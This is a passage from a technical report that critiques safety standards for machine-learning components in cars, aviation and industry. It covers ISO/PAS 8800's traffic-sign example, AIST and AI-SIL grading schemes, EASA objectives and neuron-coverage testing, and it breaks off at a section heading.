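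The specification suggests further methods designed for AI but doesn't grade them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* gives examples, including robustness tests with noisy inputs, searches that use the network's gradients to find difficult cases, and cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly divide the data into different training and test sets.

Annex H has about five pages on typical performance metrics. Setting a threshold for a metric is harder than choosing the metric, and Ansys considers deriving thresholds "of utmost importance". The subclause on metrics, measurements and threshold design is about one page long, according to the contents list in ISO's preview.

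### A traffic-sign detector

Hawkins wrote a worked example for BSI in January 2025 in which a camera and a neural network detect traffic signs for an automated car. The network draws a box around each sign and classifies it. Other software combines the results from successive frames with information from other sensors, then decides whether to brake. Hawkins turns the example's three safety requirements (SR) for stop signs into two machine-learning requirements (MLR).

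| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, report none, apparently with a probability above 99% per frame |
| SR3 | Locate stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| MLR1 | Achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
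| MLR2 | Meet MLR1 in all the listed conditions, such as rain, fog and glare |

The 95% in SR1 is supposed to come from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The team works out how many signs the car will meet and how many detections it needs for each sign to stop safely. Hawkins describes this reasoning but leaves out the acceptable number and the other inputs, so readers cannot tell whether 95% is strict enough.

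The distribution of misses also matters, as it does for the warehouse robot. A network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth still achieves 95%. A separate limit on signs that the network misses in every frame would rule this out.

SR2 similarly depends on the software that receives the detections. If the camera takes ten frames per second, a false detection in 1% of frames means one every ten seconds on average. The car would be undrivable if it braked for each one.

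### Does 0.90 imply 95%?

Mean average precision combines recall, the share of real signs that the network finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. When engineers lower the confidence required to report a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision is normally the mean of this area over several classes of object, or over several rules for how closely a detected box must match the labelled one.

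Suppose a test has 1,000 frames with a stop sign. A network finds the sign in 900 of them, misses it in the other 100 at every setting, and never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and counts as 0 beyond that, so its average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90. The network meets MLR1 but fails SR1 because it detects the sign in only 90% of frames.

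A second network can detect signs in 950 frames, with a precision of 0.9 at every setting. It meets SR1 but fails MLR1, because its average precision is only 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. At its highest recall, it produces about 106 false alarms. If the test also includes 100,000 frames without a stop sign, about 0.1% of them have a false alarm, which is well within SR2. The first network passes MLR1 even though it misses twice as many signs.

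So an average precision of 0.90 does not imply 95% recall. Raising the minimum to 0.95 would help, because average precision cannot exceed the highest recall the network reaches. But the car uses one confidence setting, and recall at that setting may be lower. It would be simpler to choose the setting first, then require at least 95% recall and separately limit false alarms per frame.

Another danger is that the mean may cover all 43 classes of sign in the dataset. A network that scored 0.93 on 42 classes and zero on stop signs would then pass with a mean of 0.908. The wording of MLR1 suggests that only stop signs count, but an assessor would need to confirm this.

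The link to SR3 is just as uncertain. Engineers usually score a detected box by intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the labelled box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box that is 5% too small in both width and height still scores about 0.90. But if the car judges distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place the sign about 5% too far away, an error of 4.2 metres at 80 metres. Other sensors could correct this, but the requirement would then depend on them too.

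Hawkins recognises that the team must justify the threshold, and proposes showing that a box overlap that violates MLR1 also violates SR3. This is the wrong way round. The team has to show that anything that violates SR3 also violates MLR1, because otherwise a network can pass the machine-learning test and still put signs in the wrong place.

### More conditions than images

MLR2 requires the same performance across six features. Rain and fog each have four levels, and glare has four settings. Ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign each have three. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 with 43 classes of sign. The dataset has about 52,000 images, so at least 22,000 of these combinations have no image.

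The example requires only the "viable" combinations. Dense fog probably rules out strong sun glare, for instance. Hawkins does not list the viable combinations, but even if only a third are viable, 24,768 remain, with about two images each. A balanced dataset would have about 1,200 images of stop signs, with about 240 set aside for internal testing. Those 240 could cover fewer than half of the 576 viable conditions for stop signs, even with only one image per condition.

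One image per condition is also very weak evidence. To support 95% detection with 95% confidence, a team needs 59 independent images without a miss. For 576 conditions, that is about 34,000 test images of stop signs alone. It would be more practical to cover every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with a half-hidden sign. About 20 well-chosen combinations can do this, so roughly 1,200 test images would be enough if the network missed none. This plan could overlook problems that arise only when three conditions occur together. Hawkins partly deals with these by asking experts for difficult cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

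The dataset also has gaps because its images come from Germany and the car will drive in the UK. The team removes signs that the UK doesn't use, but the dataset still lacks signs that only the UK uses. The team also checks that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. But German traffic drives on the right, so most roadside signs appear on the opposite side of the picture from where they would in the UK.

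The team has too few images of heavy rain, so it creates more with generative AI and checks a random sample of them. These images are reasonable as extra training data but weaker as test evidence, because a network might cope with artificial rain and still fail in real rain.

The example handles independence well because people outside the development team create the verification dataset, which reduces the risk of choosing test images that suit the network. The developers train many candidate networks and pick one using their internal test data, so some of its apparent advantage may be luck, which testing on the separate verification data can reveal.

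For fog, the team adds artificial haze to images and finds that the selected network keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. MLR2 also includes "high" fog, but the example does not give a haze level for it. The example also does not measure how well people spot signs in fog, although the stated aim is to do no worse than a competent driver. Hawkins accepts that the results may lead the team to allow the car to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a reliable way to detect when fog exceeds that level.

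The example shows one pass through a process that Hawkins expects teams to repeat many times, and it doesn't address every requirement, so it would be unfair to treat these gaps as failures of a finished safety case. The gaps still matter because other teams will probably copy the example.

### What a graded table would have added

The example gives no ASIL. A graded table would have required the team to state one and do at least what the table recommends for that level. One row could require a minimum number of real images for each important condition, with a higher minimum at ASIL D than at ASIL A. Another could require people outside the project, or outside the company, to create the verification data. An assessor could check both requirements quickly, and companies would find it harder to justify skipping expensive work.

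But a table would probably not have exposed the error in MLR1. A row that recommended measuring mean average precision would have made things worse, because the team could have ticked it off. The error is visible because Hawkins wrote down both the safety requirement and the machine-learning requirement meant to ensure it is met. If there were an assurance claim point between the two requirements, the team would have to justify the link.

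ASIL columns would also leave out some components that need attention. Engineers determine the ASIL from the severity of a possible injury, the driver's exposure to the situation, and how easily people can control it. Low-risk combinations get the label QM (quality management) instead of an ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature there. The ISO 26262 risk analysis results in QM, partly because the driver remains responsible.

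Under ISO 21448, the same hazard requires further assessment because it could cause injury and the driver may not always be able to control it. A table with columns only for ASILs A to D would have no recommendations for this software. A committee could add a QM column or base the grades on the risk from functional insufficiencies as well as malfunctions.

The main weakness of relying on an argument is that its quality depends on the people who write and review it. The developers want their product approved, and a reviewer needs to understand both safety and machine learning to notice that 0.90 does not ensure 95%. A few graded minimum requirements alongside the argument would give reviewers something definite to insist on. The committee's objection to detailed requirements applies much less to independent test data than to particular training methods, because independent testing is unlikely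 to go out of date.

### Unclear requirements and missing targets

O'Brien reports that people have not yet agreed how to meet the specification's requirements, including how to demonstrate that the AI risk is acceptable. O'Brien also gives the main argument for leaving the requirements open, that companies can develop their own techniques. This helps a company with its own researchers, but a smaller supplier may only find out what an assessor expects after doing the work.

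Werling and colleagues object more fundamentally that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that this has not happened for systems that can't rely on a driver's constant supervision. Their paper describes the safety framework for BMW's first system that lets drivers stop watching the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Nolte and colleagues add that the specification requires traceability from the vehicle's safety to the AI but gives no specific guidance on how to achieve it.

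ISO places hazard and risk analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves it to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and, for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083. This division is sensible because the acceptable number of accidents doesn't depend on whether a car uses AI. But it helps only if the other standards cover this analysis adequately, and Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague on it.

An attempt by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how difficult it is. They require the software that recognises whether the car is on a suitable road to make at least 99% of its classifications correctly, and to make at most one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, of which 1,800 could be wrong under the first requirement but only one under the second.

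Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an overall target. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the target can be met only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. The paper does not show this, so its thresholds may be less consistent than their precision suggests. They present the numbers as a proof of concept and recommend tightening them if tests show too much risk.

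A formula that O'Brien recommends can help with one part of the problem, which is how a component's failure rate changes with the conditions of use:

λ_O = Σ λ(x)·p_O(x)

Here λ(x) is the failure rate in condition x, and p_O(x) is how often that condition occurs in the area of operation O. Suppose a detector misses stop signs in 1% of frames in clear weather and 20% in fog. In a region with fog 5% of the time, it misses 1.95% overall and meets SR1. With fog 25% of the time, it misses 5.75% and fails SR1. A team can use this calculation to check whether results from one country support use in another, but it still has to measure λ(x) in every important condition.

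Despite these problems, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning among the standards it compares. It also concludes that these standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

### The planned ISO 8800 series

ISO now lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a new series that will be full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements and the safety life cycle, independent of any particular AI technology or application. Later parts are to add more detailed requirements for specific methods such as machine learning.

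This structure could reduce the committee's worry about the pace of change, because the committee could leave the general requirements alone for years and revise the part on machine learning more often. Graded recommendations would also fit naturally in that later part, but the published scopes do not mention ASILs or grades.

ISO began work on two technical reports on 2 June 2026. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, planned as TR 25026, could help teams choose metrics that match their safety requirements. The other, planned as TR 25016, will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Neither can set requirements, because both are technical reports. TR 25016 would be most useful if it included complete calculations, from an acceptable number of missed stop signs to the number of test images a team needs.

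## Schemes that attach grades to measures for learned components

The ISO/PAS 8800 committee considered the uses of AI in cars too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements. Other schemes do use grades. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) sorts measures into low, middle and high requirements. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes adjusting the safety integrity level (SIL) for the complexity of the task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades what developers have to demonstrate and lets them choose the techniques.

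| Scheme | What has a grade | Scale | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIST guideline | Measures for data and training | Low, middle, high | The nature of the product |
| AI-SIL | Measures for development and verification | A SIL adjusted for complexity | The risk and the difficulty of the task |
| EASA guidance | Objectives | Assurance level and AI level | The harm a failure could cause, and the role people keep |

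Developers normally work out the level themselves. In aviation, the authority then has to accept it.

### The AIST guideline and TR 5469

AIST published its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in Japanese in June 2020 and released a new edition each year until the fourth, in December 2023. The fourth is still in use; the *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has an appendix on it. AIST's website lists the English translation of the fourth edition as "to be published", so English readers have to use the third, from January 2023. The guideline went through four editions in three and a half years, while the software tables in IEC 61508 have not changed since 2010.

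The *ML Quality Management Guideline* has quality goals for safety, performance and fairness. According to its OECD catalogue entry (2025), the goals depend on the nature of the product, and developers manage them through eight criteria. A high level therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a product is dangerous. For example, a program that ranks job applicants could need strict fairness measures although it cannot injure anyone.

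Some of the demand for such a scale came from industry. A plant-safety document on the website of Japan's fire and disaster agency, FDMA, quotes a plant owner who would trust AI only with unimportant equipment, because nobody had sufficiently assessed its reliability. The owner added that unimportant equipment might not need inspecting at all. An AI vendor complained that plant owners were hard to convince.

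Annex C of TR 5469 takes most of its content from the guideline. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it covers the analysis of risks in the data, the coverage of those risks, the diversity of the data, and robustness. Each subject has requirements at low, middle and high levels, and a team working at one level must also meet those of any lower level.

The committee adopted the levels without a rule for choosing one, and the annex doesn't relate them to SILs. A team developing a SIL 2 function therefore can't tell whether it needs the middle or the high requirements. Even with such a rule, the three levels could not simply replace the four SILs, because the guideline also uses them for performance and fairness.

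### From a list of causes to a fault tree

The analysis of risks in the data best shows how the requirements grow. The neural network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near is again the example.

At the Low grade, the team examines and records the main causes that could make the system less safe, then designs the data around them. If those causes include steam, poor light and people kneeling, for example, every image has attribute labels for whether there is steam, how bright the scene is and the person's posture.

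**Middle.** The team now analyses the risks to the whole system, their impact, and whether any measure already deals with them, "with a certain level of engineering coverage". It also studies which workplace features are difficult for machine learning. For example, a shiny floor may be harmless to people but can produce reflections that the network mistakes for people. The team must record why it chose each attribute and its possible values, such as why it distinguishes three levels of steam rather than two.

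At the **High** grade, the team also investigates past results, both its own and other people's, and does an engineering analysis such as a fault tree. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, here the arm continuing to move when someone is near, and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. One branch might be that the person is kneeling and half hidden by a pallet.

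Suppose the person is kneeling in 1% of encounters and half hidden in 10%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.1% of encounters. But people often kneel to work on a pallet, which can partly hide them. If the person is half hidden in half of the kneeling encounters, the combination occurs in 0.5% of all encounters, five times as often. A team at the low level could have listed "kneeling" and "hidden" separately and never collected a picture of both. The team can use the fault tree to identify which pictures it needs.

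A fault tree contains only causes that somebody has thought of, so it makes sense to combine it with past results. An accident report from another warehouse may describe a cause that nobody on the team would have imagined, such as a worker carrying a mirror.

The work clearly increases from level to level, but an assessor would struggle to say when a team has done enough. The annex gives no measure for "a certain level of engineering coverage" and doesn't indicate how many past projects to study. It also doesn't indicate how far down to take the fault tree, so a team could claim the high level with a tree of six boxes.

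For safety functions, much of the work at the middle level should already be required at the lowest level. IEC 61508 requires a hazard and risk analysis before anyone assigns a SIL, so even a SIL 1 project should already have studied the risks to the whole system.

### Coverage, diversity and robustness

The other three subjects follow the same pattern.

| Subject | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
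| Coverage | Some data for each major risk factor and for serious combinations | In principle, every pair of values for the most relevant factors | A coverage standard for each risk, possibly every group of three values |
| Diversity | Sources and sampling without bias | Comparison with how often each case should occur | Checks for unwanted correlations within each case |
| Robustness | Regularisation, cross-validation, randomised training, trying different model sizes | Adversarial training, smoothing, tests with adversarial examples | Maximum safe radius, formally checked training and smoothing |

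**Coverage** has the clearest steps. In the traffic-sign example that Hawkins wrote for ISO/PAS 8800, rain, fog and glare each had four settings, and three other conditions each had three. Four images are enough to include every setting at least once. Covering every pair of settings takes at least 16 images, because rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 combinations. Covering every group of three settings takes at least 64, and covering every full combination takes 1,728. An assessor can count the combinations with a short program.

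The idea comes from software testing. A grade that also specified the number of images per combination would be much stronger.

A team that cannot get enough training data for a case may loosen the coverage standard and check that case individually in system integration tests, against the original standard. This exception is among the low requirements, but it also applies at the higher levels, which include those requirements. It may be the only practical option for a rare and dangerous situation, but it also means that data sets recorded as having "high" coverage could be quite different.

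The hardest **diversity** requirement applies even at the low level, where the team has to obtain and sample data so that "no bias is found". Nobody can guarantee this, and a team could meet the requirement by not looking very hard. The middle level is more useful because it involves numbers. If 5% of the people near the robot are kneeling, a representative set of 10,000 images should include about 500 kneeling people, give or take 45. A set with only 200 clearly doesn't match the workplace.

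A dataset that perfectly matches operating conditions can also be dangerous. If only 0.2% of encounters involve someone lying on the floor, a matching set of 10,000 images has about 20 such images, which is probably too few for training. Salay and Czarnecki recommended including more examples of riskier situations for this reason. A team should use a matching set to estimate how often the network fails overall, and an enriched set for training and for testing rare cases. The annex's requirement to check for deviations needs an exception for deliberate ones.

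At the high level, the team looks for correlations in the data that its attributes don't cover. For example, all the pictures of kneeling people might come from one hall with a green floor, so that the network learns to associate green with kneeling. Feature extraction, which summarises each image as a list of numbers, can expose such a pattern even if nobody labelled floor colours.

**Robustness** is the only subject for which the annex mostly names techniques, so it looks most like an IEC 61508 table. The low level consists of ordinary good practice, such as regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details in the training data. At the middle level, developers train and test the network with inputs altered to mislead it. At the high level, the committee expected "some forms of numerical or formal analysis for stability".

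The maximum safe radius is the largest change to an input that provably leaves the result the same. For a network with a linear formula it is easy to calculate. Suppose the score for an image is f(x) = c + Σ w_j·x_j, where each pixel x_j has a brightness from 0 to 1, and the robot stops if the score is above zero. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the score changes by at most ε·Σ|w_j|. The safe radius is therefore

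r = f(x) / Σ|w_j|.

With a score of 2 and weights whose absolute values add up to 100, r is 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in a typical image. In a network with rectified linear units, this formula holds only while the same units stay active. The analysis then has to cover every reachable activation pattern, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

However, the annex lists evaluating this radius without setting a minimum. A team that calculates a radius of 0.0001 has applied the high-level technique, even though the result shows that the network is fragile. A middle-level team whose network withstands its adversarial tests would have better evidence than this team.

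The annex orders the measures by effort and thoroughness and attributes them to the literature, but it does not compare networks developed at different levels. More thorough data analysis can reasonably be expected to find more problems. The benefit of more demanding robustness measures is less certain, because adversarial training can reduce a network's accuracy on ordinary images. A robot may be more likely to encounter these, such as a view of a worker in good light, than deliberately altered images.

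### Adding complexity to the SIL

The SIL depends on risk, not on how hard the software is to build, so in IEC 61508 a pressure comparison and a person detector at SIL 2 use the same column of the same tables. The proposal by Diemert, Millet, Groves and Joyce extends the principle behind the tables, that riskier functions need more rigorous development, to account for the difficulty of the task. Diemert had earlier worked with Serna and others on matching machine-learning techniques to ISO 26262.

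Diemert and colleagues propose a four-step procedure and illustrate it with applications from the car, aviation and medical industries. The team first assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) in the usual way. It then assesses the complexity of the learned component's task in terms of "input entropy" and "output non-determinism". It combines that complexity with the SIL to obtain an AI-SIL, and uses the AI-SIL to select techniques for development and verification.

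Entropy measures how much information it takes, on average, to identify which input has occurred. If each input x has the probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x).

If the battery monitor from the earlier example estimates charge from three 12-bit measurements, its input has an entropy of at most 36 bits. If the person detector takes a black-and-white camera image of 640 by 480 pixels with 8 bits each, its input can have an entropy of up to 2,457,600 bits. The actual entropy is much lower because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but it is still far above 36 bits.

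Output non-determinism can be defined similarly as H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the correct output that remains once the input is known. This is zero for a pressure limit, because the reading determines the correct output, but above zero for a blurred photograph in which a dark shape could be a person or a coat. The uncertainty comes from the task rather than the program, since a network with frozen parameters always gives the same answer to the same photograph.

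If both networks perform SIL 2 functions, the older tables recommend the same measures for both. Under the proposal, the person detector's greater complexity can justify stricter measures. This would fill a gap in TR 5469, whose classification does not depend on the SIL.

Braband and Schäbe argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that engineers determine a SIL by treating the control system as a black box, so they can use the same method whether or not the system contains AI. Only the rules for assessing whether the system meets its SIL may need to differ. An AI-SIL is consistent with this division as long as the original SIL remains the target and complexity affects only the effort needed to reach it. A rule that let low complexity reduce the requirements below those for the original SIL would be hard to defend.

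### Is entropy a good measure of difficulty?

Entropy can be a poor criterion, though it is attractive because it sounds measurable. A program that decides whether a photograph is bright or dark has the same input entropy as a person detector that receives the same photographs, but the brightness program's task is trivial and a reviewer can check its formula by hand.

These two measures can also make a hard task look easy. Suppose a component receives 64 on/off signals and has to report whether an odd number of them are on. The input has at most 64 bits of entropy and fully determines the output. But changing any one signal reverses the correct answer, so the component cannot safely treat similar inputs alike, which is what most networks learn to do.

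A strict numerical rule could favor worse engineering. If the team halves the camera's resolution in both directions, the upper limit on input entropy falls to a quarter, but a person who covered 1,500 pixels now covers 375 and may be harder to detect. Random noise in a cheap camera would raise the entropy without making the scene any more complicated.

Engineers could avoid these problems by judging complexity qualitatively, perhaps from the variety of situations the component must distinguish. Two assessors might then disagree about whether a task has medium or high complexity, and the rating could determine whether a project needs another year of testing. The SIL is also uncertain, since it depends on estimates of how often people are exposed to a hazard, but combining it with a second uncertain judgement is still a weakness.

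An AI-SIL also needs good tables to refer to. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from the ExamAI project, had already considered technique tables for particular kinds of AI, with measures that depend on the SIL. It required the new measures to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for programmed software at the same SIL. This condition is sensible but difficult to check, because nobody has measured how effective either set of measures is.

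The proposal seems to have attracted little published response. Its most useful contribution is probably the second axis, which a committee could keep while replacing entropy with a criterion closer to the problem, such as whether anyone can specify the correct output.

### What EASA grades

EASA's main guidance is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It consists largely of objectives, or things an applicant for approval has to demonstrate. A separate part covers proportionality, meaning how much of this an applicant needs to do. That depends on the assurance level, which reflects how serious a failure would be, and the AI level, which describes how people and the system share the work.

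EASA (2026) describes four AI levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| AI level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | A program sorts old flight data |
| 1 | Assists people with information, analysis or decisions | A display outlines the runway for the pilot |
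| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system selects a radio frequency while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone chooses where to make an emergency landing |

The two scales can rank systems differently. A system that outlines the runway only assists the pilot, but a wrong outline could contribute to a fatal crash. A system that automatically dims the cabin lights needs no supervision and can do little harm. Grading by autonomy alone would lead to too much effort being spent on the lights.

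Human oversight is also less reassuring than it sounds. Braband and Schäbe suggested that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. EASA is more cautious, because people may trust a system too much or too little, and putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself. EASA's position is more convincing for any task in which people have only seconds to react. In the last seconds before landing, for example, a pilot who could in theory ignore the display may not have time to notice that it is wrong.

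EASA uses a different criterion for development tools. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the output is used without such a check, the evidence for the tool should match the risk. This is close to CENELEC's reasoning about railway tools, but EASA includes a principle for deciding unforeseen cases.

### An objective is not a technique

For data, an applicant has to explain how it selected, labelled and protected the data sets, and why they represent the conditions of use. For learning, it has to show that the model performs well enough, including on new inputs (generalisation) and under disturbances (robustness). Under the second issue of the concept paper, applicants are also expected to provide numerical bounds on generalisation.

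EASA's guidance on learned components doesn't prescribe tools or methods. Under the AIST scheme, a team at the middle level would check the list for adversarial training. An EASA applicant could use a different method if it can show that the model is robust. EASA's guidance therefore goes out of date more slowly, because better methods can come into use without a revision.

DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, takes this approach. It has 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. But some of these objectives in effect require a specific technique. One of the few added at Level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which IEC 61508 also recommends most strongly at SIL 4.

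An objective can still be too loose. Suppose an applicant tests a network on 10,000 independent images without an error and has to give an upper bound on its true error rate. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the number of observed errors. With 95% confidence, the true rate exceeds the observed one by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2n),

where n is the number of images. For 10,000 images this is about 1.2%. The calculation for failure-free testing, which uses the fact that there were no errors, gives 0.03% from the same images. Both are valid bounds on generalisation, yet one is about 40 times stricter.

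If the applicant instead derives a bound from the training data and the size of the network, it can easily exceed 100% for a large network. This is still a numerical bound, but even a network that got everything wrong would satisfy it. The objective therefore works only if somebody sets a limit for the particular function. The table of assurance levels shows which objectives apply, but the limit has to come from the safety assessment.

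Grading objectives therefore moves work from the committee to the applicant and the authority, whose staff need to recognise a meaningless bound. EASA appears aware of this burden, since it encourages other authorities to build groups with expertise in safety, data, human factors and law, and to discuss new applications before companies apply. A small authority with two engineers might find a list of techniques with minimum numbers more useful.

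### EASA's rules in 2025 and 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA has begun to turn it into rules. EASA's terms of reference divide the work into three tasks: creating a general framework in response to the EU's AI Act, developing generic "acceptable means of compliance" with guidance, and adapting the rules for individual parts of aviation. An acceptable means of compliance is a method the authority recognises in advance as meeting a rule. Applicants can normally propose another method, but they must show that it works equally well.

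This could bring techniques back into the scheme. If EASA recognised one way of checking labels, for example, most companies would probably use it to avoid an argument. That method would then become the standard in practice, even though the objective would still allow others.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA intends it to support AI in the areas of aviation that the AI Act covers, and later in others. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez lists the classification of AI systems, their operational domain and risk assessment among the proposal's main subjects. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody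 can understand or track.

According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026), the proposal also allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". That is more encouraging than EN 50716, which advises against machine learning from SIL 1 upwards. Companies could gain experience with less critical functions first, which would give EASA some evidence for decisions about more critical ones.

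AIN also reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation. EASA's account of its work for the September conference does not mention this second proposal. That month, Ryan (2026) described the agency in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* as still moving towards domain-specific requirements.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. These additions will test how widely the objectives apply. A rule-based program may have no training data to label. A system that learns by trial and error in a simulator generates its own data, so the quality of the simulator matters more than the selection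 of images.

### Do higher levels lead to fewer failures?

No one appears to have shown, for any of the three schemes, that a higher grade makes a system safer. AIST gives no failure figures for its levels. The AI-SIL examples can show only that engineers are able to follow the procedure. EASA is still consulting on its framework, so there is no fleet of aircraft approved under it to study.

The schemes inherit this problem from ordinary software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that engineers rely on increasingly rigorous techniques for such software. Applying that approach to learned components assumes that more rigour reduces failures there too, although the techniques are different.

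Learned components do have error rates, but these rates are easy to misuse. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80–99%, with the hazard rates that SILs allow. At SIL 4, a function must cause fewer than one hazard per 100 million hours. The two figures can't be compared directly, however large the gap looks, because accuracy counts errors per input and the hazard rate counts hazards per hour.

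If a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, a SIL 4 detector may miss at most one obstacle in 100,000. If the detector is 99% accurate per image and its errors are independent, it has a one in a million chance of missing the obstacle in three successive images, which meets the target. But as with the warehouse robot, errors can share a cause, such as snow. In that case the probability of missing it in all three may be close to one in 100, which is 1,000 times too high. A grade would need evidence that its measures reduce these shared errors. ExamAI doubted that AI could meet such targets in practice, citing the SIL 4 limit of one failure in 10,000 demands.

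Field data could show whether a higher level helps, but only slowly. Suppose robots developed at the middle level fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the high level halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study would need roughly 70 dangerous failures across both groups. Each group would have to run for about 4.5 million hours, equivalent to some 500 robots running continuously for a year. If the middle-level robots failed only once in 10 million hours, each group would need about 50,000 robots running for a year.

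The comparison might also be unfair, because companies would use the high level for the most dangerous jobs and give those projects their best engineers. The harder jobs might make the high-level robots fail more often, and the better engineers might make them fail less often, regardless of the level.

An experiment with test images would be cheaper. Researchers could give many teams the same detection task, randomly assign half of them the AIST middle requirements and half the high ones, and test all the networks on images that no team had seen. Suppose the high requirements reduced the average miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, and individual teams' rates typically varied by half a percentage point. About 16 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would measure missed people in images rather than accidents, but it would give a committee evidence for ranking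 one requirement above another.

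## What is known about how well candidate techniques work

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on a whole list of measures, but researchers have tested individual techniques. Two of these, neuron coverage and formal verification of robustness, are obvious candidates for a graded table. They are the neural-network counterparts of code coverage and formal proof, which IEC 61508 already grades.

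Before marking either technique as HR, a committee would want to know whether it finds or prevents dangerous failures, and does so better than ordinary testing at the same cost. The evidence should also come from failures like those that matter in use, because a technique that detects altered pictures of handwritten digits may not help protect a worker kneeling in steam.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units, called neurons, that at least one test input activates above a threshold. Suppose a tiny person detector has four neurons and a team tests it with two images.

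| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Person kneeling | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the two images activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 between them, so coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron 2 no longer counts as activated and coverage is 50%. Coverage is the same whether or not the network detected either person, because the calculation doesn't include the correct answer.

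The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts only neurons that every test input activates. This is presumably a mistake, since adding tests could then never raise the coverage. A standard would have to specify the formula and the activation threshold before two teams could compare their figures.

Pei and colleagues compared a neuron that no test has activated to a line of code that no test has run. In most of their networks, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons, so more tests could still raise neuron coverage. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and its own tests still found errors after coverage had reached that level.

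The DeepXplore program starts with an image that several networks classify in the same way. It then changes the image step by step to increase

D(x) + λ·a(x),

where D measures how far one network disagrees with the others, a is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ sets the balance between the two. Disagreement between the networks takes the place of a human label. In one example, a driving network steered correctly on a bend, but turned towards the guardrail when the program darkened the picture.

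Pei and colleagues' test-generation program found thousands of errors in 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, on average one per second on a laptop. The generated inputs reached about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them raised accuracy by up to 3%. These results made neuron coverage popular, but the program generated inputs to increase both coverage and disagreement between networks, so the results don't show which of the two was responsible for finding the errors.

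### Does higher coverage find more faults?

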